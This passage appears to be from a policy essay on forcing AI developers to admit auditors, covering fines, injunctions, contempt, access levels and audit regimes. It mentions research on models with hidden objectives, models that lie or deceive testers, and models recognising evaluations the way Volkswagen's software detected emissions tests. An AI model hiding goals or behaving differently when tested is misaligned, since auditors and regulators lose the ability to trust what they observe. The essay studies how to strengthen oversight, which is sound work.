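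An appeal also carries some risk for a developer. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the Court of Justice can increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it. Suing doesn't help the developer outlast the time limit for imposing a fine, because the Commission's implementing regulation suspends that limit while the court considers the case.

### Why a court order differs from a fine

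A company that pays a fixed fine may feel that it has bought the right to refuse an audit. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect at Israeli day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness.

An injunction is a court order to do something, such as hand over a training log, or to stop doing something, and it doesn't let a company choose to pay a fine instead of complying. If the company disobeys, the other side can ask the judge to hold it in contempt. In civil contempt, the judge imposes a sanction that lasts until the company complies, often a daily fine that the judge can raise if it doesn't work. The judge can also jail an executive who has the power to comply but refuses, which gives the executive a personal stake in the decision that a corporate fine doesn't. Criminal contempt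 punishes past disobedience, and the company can't end the punishment by complying later.

Civil contempt can force a company to comply quickly. On 17 January 2023, a federal judge issued a search warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account. Twitter missed the 27 January deadline because it first wanted to challenge an order barring it from telling Trump about the warrant. On 7 February the judge held the company in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 for the first day of further delay, doubling each day after that. Twitter finished handing over the data two days later and owed $350,000.

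Even a small fine grows quickly if it doubles each day. If the imaginary developer kept refusing under the same schedule, its total fine would pass the AI Act's $1.95 billion maximum on the sixteenth day. The appeals court upheld Twitter's fine but noted that such a schedule would generally need a limit on the daily amount, so few judges would let the total grow that large.

Contempt works best when the order is simple. A judge can't hold a company in contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order prohibited the company's conduct. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that a mining union was entitled to a jury trial before it could be fined $52 million for violating detailed limits on its conduct during a strike. The Court considered ordinary civil contempt better suited to orders to produce documents. An auditor therefore has another reason to seek an order for named logs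 instead of one for general cooperation.

Even a fairly clear order can fail for a long time if a company would lose a lot by obeying. In 2021 a California judge ordered Apple to let app makers direct customers to other payment methods. In January 2024 Apple announced how it would comply, which included charging a new commission on purchases made through those other methods. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had deliberately evaded her order, but by then Apple had discouraged outside payments for more than a year.

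Civil contempt also can't recover logs the developer has deleted. But federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for someone who destroys records to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. An engineer who deletes the logs at a manager's suggestion therefore risks far more than the company does by openly refusing to provide them.

### Apple's monitor and X Corp.'s privacy assessments

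Apple has also fought an outside examiner. In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered the company to accept a monitor for two years, and in October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to check Apple's policies and training on competition law.

Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview directors and senior executives. His first bill, for about two weeks' work, was roughly $138,000. Apple earned that in less than half a minute, so the fee can hardly have been the main burden. The interviews took up executives' time and exposed them to questions they hadn't chosen. A developer that refused an audit would spare its executives both.

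Apple asked the courts to suspend the monitoring while it appealed. The appeals court paused Bromwich's work on 21 January 2014, then denied Apple's request and let him resume on 10 February. The pause lasted 20 days, which would cover almost the whole period before the release in the test case. The court also narrowed the audit by making clear that Bromwich should check whether Apple had suitable policies and taught them to its staff, not investigate whether individual employees were breaking the law.

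In May 2015 the appeals court refused to remove Bromwich. It criticised him for giving evidence on the government's side of the dispute, which was fair because he was supposed to work for the court. His appointment ended that October, after the two years Cote had ordered. Apple's objections delayed and limited his work, but did not let the company avoid it.

In May 2022 Twitter, now X Corp., agreed to pay $150 million for violating a Federal Trade Commission order on privacy and security. That was about 3% of its revenue in the previous year, the same share as the AI Act's maximum fine. A new FTC order required independent assessments of its privacy and security programme every two years for 20 years. X Corp. later tried to escape that order.

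Elon Musk bought the company that October and dismissed much of its staff. The FTC then sent it hundreds of demands for information and sought to question Musk under oath. In July 2023 X asked a federal court to end or change the order and to block the questioning. It accused the FTC of pressuring Ernst & Young, the company's assessor, which had withdrawn. A partner at the firm had testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the result before the work had begun. If he was right, the assessor's independence was at risk from the regulator as well as the company.

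In November the judge rejected X's request. He concluded that he had no power to change an order issued by the FTC rather than the court, so his ruling did not settle whether the FTC had acted improperly. After four months on the case, X still had to undergo the assessments.

The FTC order also affected what employees were willing to do. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, reported in 2024 that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to Twitter's systems. Security employees limited that access, which she said prevented a violation of the order. A legal duty can give an engineer a reason to resist a manager's instruction before any court gets involved.

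### Which remedies arrive before a release

Companies can release a new model within weeks, so a slow penalty may have no effect on the release even if it is large.

| Remedy | Speed | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | 15 months for IFF and 20 months for E.ON Energie, under competition law | No |
| EU interim measure | No fixed timetable | Yes, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage |
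| Illinois penalty | No fixed timetable; the attorney general has to win a lawsuit | No |
| FRONTIER Act injunction over access | Possibly days or weeks, if a judge treats it as urgent | Probably not, since release doesn't depend on an assessment |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | As soon as the government serves it | Yes, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Contempt of court | 23 days from warrant to full compliance for Twitter | Only if the original order covered the release |

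A trading ban would be slower than most of these, because Congress gave foreign audit firms two years to admit inspectors.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order is the fastest way to stop a model. The commerce secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could intervene only over constitutional claims. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by releasing a slightly retrained copy.

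The order could also stop internal use. The measures in the European Commission's edition of Article 93 mainly concern a model's availability on the market, so a developer might obey them and still use the model for its own research.

Under both the bill and the EU's rules, a refusal to provide logs would not justify an urgent halt without separate evidence of danger.

### What the developer in the test case would choose

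The developer's choice depends partly on what the auditor would find. If the logs contain nothing worse than failed experiments and the release doesn't have to wait for the audit, the developer would gain little by withholding the logs, and refusing might alarm its customers. It would therefore probably agree once the auditor had promised to protect its secrets.

Suppose the logs show that the model deceived its testers, and that an honest audit would force the developer to spend six months retraining it. On the same assumptions, refusing would protect about $3.25 billion in profit, which is more than any penalty in the first table. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to refuse an audit when it is most needed, and raising the Illinois penalty tenfold would not change this developer's decision.

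If the release could be held back until the auditor had the logs, the developer would lose sales whether it complied or refused, so hiding the logs would no longer protect the $3.25 billion. The developer might still refuse if it wanted the model mainly for its own research, unless the hold also covered internal use.

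## Can an auditor learn enough from a company that resists?

A court can order a developer to admit an auditor, but the auditor will still work on computers the developer runs. The developer also knows which records exist, while the auditor has to guess what to ask for. A developer that resents the order could hand over ten million log entries without an index, or supply a model that differs slightly from the one it plans to release. How much the auditor learns depends on how deep its access goes and whether it can find evidence the developer doesn't control.

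### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors more access than a customer has. It distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Show that a failure exists by producing it | Rule out other failures, or test the model separately from the filters around it |
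| Some internal signals ("grey-box") | See, for example, the probability the model gave each word | Retrain the model or study most of its inner workings |
| The whole model ("white-box") | Search for failures more efficiently, and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | Learn how the developer trained it or what the staff knew |
| Documents, data and staff ("outside-the-box") | Trace a fault to a decision, and check how the developer responded to warnings | Confirm that the model behaves as the documents describe |

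Nobody can try every possible question, so an auditor limited to queries can't prove that a model is free of a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only ask questions has to look for flattery in the answers, while one who can see inside the model can check whether its internal signals differ between conservative and liberal users. If no method can use those signals to distinguish the two groups, the model is unlikely to treat them differently.

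In 2021, however, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which benefits from wider access, but they cite published experiments that others can check. They also admit that methods for interpreting models are imperfect, so even full access may not give the auditor an answer.

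### Whether more queries can replace deeper access

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor without deep access to a model can make up for the lack with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's work, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could use and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times, then drew lines through the combinations that performed equally well. These lines show how much of one resource an auditor would need to replace another.

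In the first task, the probes estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Extra queries generally reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is calculated from two averages of the model's outputs, and any customer can see those outputs.

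The second task came closer to auditing a dishonest company. A developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on how well they separated honest responses from manipulated ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Probes that used only the model's final answer scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. Probes with access to every layer averaged about 0.7.

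For the third task, the probes had to detect lies told by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without access to any internal layer, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 on average. Probes with access to one layer scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Access to further layers usually added little. On kinds of lie that the probes hadn't been trained on, the average score fell to 0.67 even with full access.

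A developer that won't hand over its whole model might agree to reveal one internal layer, and for some questions the auditor would learn nearly as much from that layer. These results are only a rough guide, though. Goyal and colleagues knew in advance which replies were lies, which a real auditor seldom knows, and they used tiny models for the first two tasks. They also didn't measure the value of training logs or interviews.

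A 2025 experiment suggests that access to training data can matter a great deal in an audit. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed the official test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats queries as the minimum an informative audit needs. According to the paper, one advantage of queries is that the answers are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this guarantee fails if the system can recognise a test.

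From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car's wheels turned. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The regulators' laboratory tests missed this even though their instruments worked properly.

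The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with equipment on board to measure emissions. In 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could rent or borrow the cars.

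The road tests revealed the discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted the real cause in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators could force the company to explain because they controlled whether it could sell the cars, and the outside tests had given them good reason to do so.

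An AI model can pass a test in the same way even if nobody designed it to cheat. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. An auditor could imitate the road tests by using ordinary customer accounts and realistic tasks. But the developer can see every query and may be able to identify the auditor, and customer accounts don't give access to models that the developer uses only internally.

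### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives auditors broad access on paper. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must hire an independent auditor every year. They must give the auditor all relevant data, let it into their premises, answer its questions and not hamper its work. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that critics had often doubted the data platforms published about themselves and had called for ways to verify it.

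Of the 19 audit reports published in 2024, only Wikipedia's contained no negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, but one failed obligation can be enough for that. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

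Missing evidence was not the main reason auditors failed to reach a conclusion. In 2025 Facebook, Instagram and Zalando had the highest share of obligations without a conclusion, between 17% and 20% each. Zalando's auditor cited insufficient evidence, but at Facebook and Instagram the main reason was that the European Commission was investigating them. An industry group advises audit firms to withhold many conclusions during an investigation, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors haven't seen. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) suggests that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. This leaves regulators without an independent opinion on the most disputed questions.

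The social network X hired a more outspoken auditor, FTI Consulting, for its first audit. X said it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately but didn't give FTI the assessment. FTI also couldn't verify that X had kept the risk documents the law requires, so it gave no conclusion on that duty. It gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the second audit. BDO withheld conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert notes that the Act doesn't require a company to keep the same auditor.

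On 5 December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. Part of the fine was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, for instance by banning them from collecting it automatically. The rest concerned the paid blue tick on user accounts and X's archive of advertisements. The fine enforced a right for outsiders whom X had neither hired nor chosen, though it was not for X's treatment of its auditor. The AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right to study a model.

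Outsiders also struggle to judge how thorough the audits were. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the public reports but couldn't verify that auditors had carried out the procedures they described. Interviewing the auditors might not help, because they have signed non-disclosure agreements.

### What a developer has reason to protect

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and give it to others. Casper and colleagues warn that even with partial access, someone might be able to use some combinations of weights and internal signals to reconstruct weights the developer withheld. An auditor might also discover a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon, and shouldn't publish that method in full.

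Developers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights on their own servers. The auditor could run and retrain the model through a special interface, or work at the company on an isolated computer. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the auditor writes its tests on a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one. That protects secrets well, but if the developer runs the tests, the auditor has to trust it to report the results honestly.

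Auditors might take a company's secrets to a rival, though Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is plausible, but auditors still add to the number of people who know the secrets. A waiting period before an auditor may join a competitor would reduce the risk. For dangerous findings, the auditor can give the full method to the developer and the regulator and publish only the conclusion.

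### Managed access and neutral experts

Arms control negotiators faced a similar conflict over military secrets. British officials tested an approach called managed access in practice inspections of their own military sites before the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted it. Under the Convention, a government can remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a banned chemical. It can also let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of opening all of them. But if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. An AI law could let developers limit auditors' access in similar ways and hold them to the same duty.

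In the late 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Russia and the United States worked on a stricter form of managed access for plutonium from nuclear weapons. A detector would measure a closed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether the contents met agreed criteria. An AI auditor could similarly run an agreed program that searches training logs for specified warning signs and reports only the matches. The auditor would still have to make sure that the logs were complete and that nobody had tampered with the program.

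Someone also has to decide whether the company is shielding too much. Casper and colleagues want developers to be able to object to specific requests and have someone rule on the objection. When a company claims that a document is confidential legal advice, European competition inspectors can take a copy in a sealed envelope, and the company can go to court before anyone opens it. An AI law could make a developer deposit a disputed log with a court-appointed expert, who would read it, pass the relevant parts to the auditor and keep the rest secret. The developer couldn't alter the deposited copy during the dispute.

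The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, has a narrower procedure. A federal or participating state official who thinks a developer has redacted too much from a published assessment can ask the Commerce Department to review the redaction within 30 days. The auditor can't start this review, and it doesn't cover evidence that the developer withheld from the auditor.

### Laws that help an auditor work around resistance

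An auditor is more likely to learn enough from an uncooperative company if employees can report problems safely, the company must keep its records, and the regulator hears directly about any refusal. Legal protection for people who test a model without permission would also help. Existing AI laws contain only some of these measures, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Protection | California's SB 53 | Illinois Act | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
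|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Staff who manage serious safety risks | Staff who manage serious safety risks | Employees, contractors and others | None |
| Records | Anything redacted from published documents, for five years | The same, plus full audit reports for longer | Technical documents on training and testing | Assessment reports and supporting material, for five years |
| Direct reports to the regulator on limited access | No compulsory audit | No | Yes, when the Commission appoints the experts | Yes, for the largest developers |
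| Testing without permission | None | None | None | None |

The Illinois General Assembly required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, send employees who use it monthly updates and share their reports with directors every quarter. The channel is useful if managers don't know about a problem, but less so if they are hiding it. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act, and it lets people go straight to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report a serious incident confidentially, but it wouldn't stop a developer from dismissing an employee who did so. None of these texts expressly protects an employee who takes a problem directly to a private auditor.

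The record-keeping duties mostly cover reports and descriptions. They don't clearly require a developer to keep its raw training logs before an auditor asks for them. A developer could therefore routinely delete logs after a month, provided that it didn't do so to obstruct an investigation. A better rule would specify which logs a developer must keep and require it to keep them until after the next audit.

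The Illinois auditor must describe the information it reviewed, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to list what the developer refused to show. The Digital Services Act requires auditors who can't reach a conclusion to explain why. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk, so officials could learn of a refusal well before the next scheduled report.

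People who test a model without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the developer's terms. They may also worry about American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a model lies. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into whether AI models are trustworthy.

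That year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Such a promise would help, but a developer could withdraw it. A statute could provide lasting protection and require testers to avoid harming users and to report dangerous flaws privately first.

### The test case with only a customer's access

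Suppose the developer in the test case refuses all three requests but lets the auditor question the model as a customer would. In three weeks the auditor could run a great many tests. A single serious failure would disprove a claim that the model never behaves that way. If no test produced one, the auditor still couldn't tell whether the model was safe, whether its refusal training was hiding a dangerous ability, or whether it had recognised the tests.

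The developer could solve much of this without giving up its secrets. It could let the auditor retrain the model through a secure interface to remove the refusal training, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. A neutral expert could search the logs for agreed warning signs, perhaps within days if the developer supplied an index.

No technical arrangement can replace the interviews. An engineer who knows about a problem could report it to California's attorney general, if the law covers her job, or to the authorities in the European Union. But the auditor might never hear about it, because those officials have no clear duty to pass it on.
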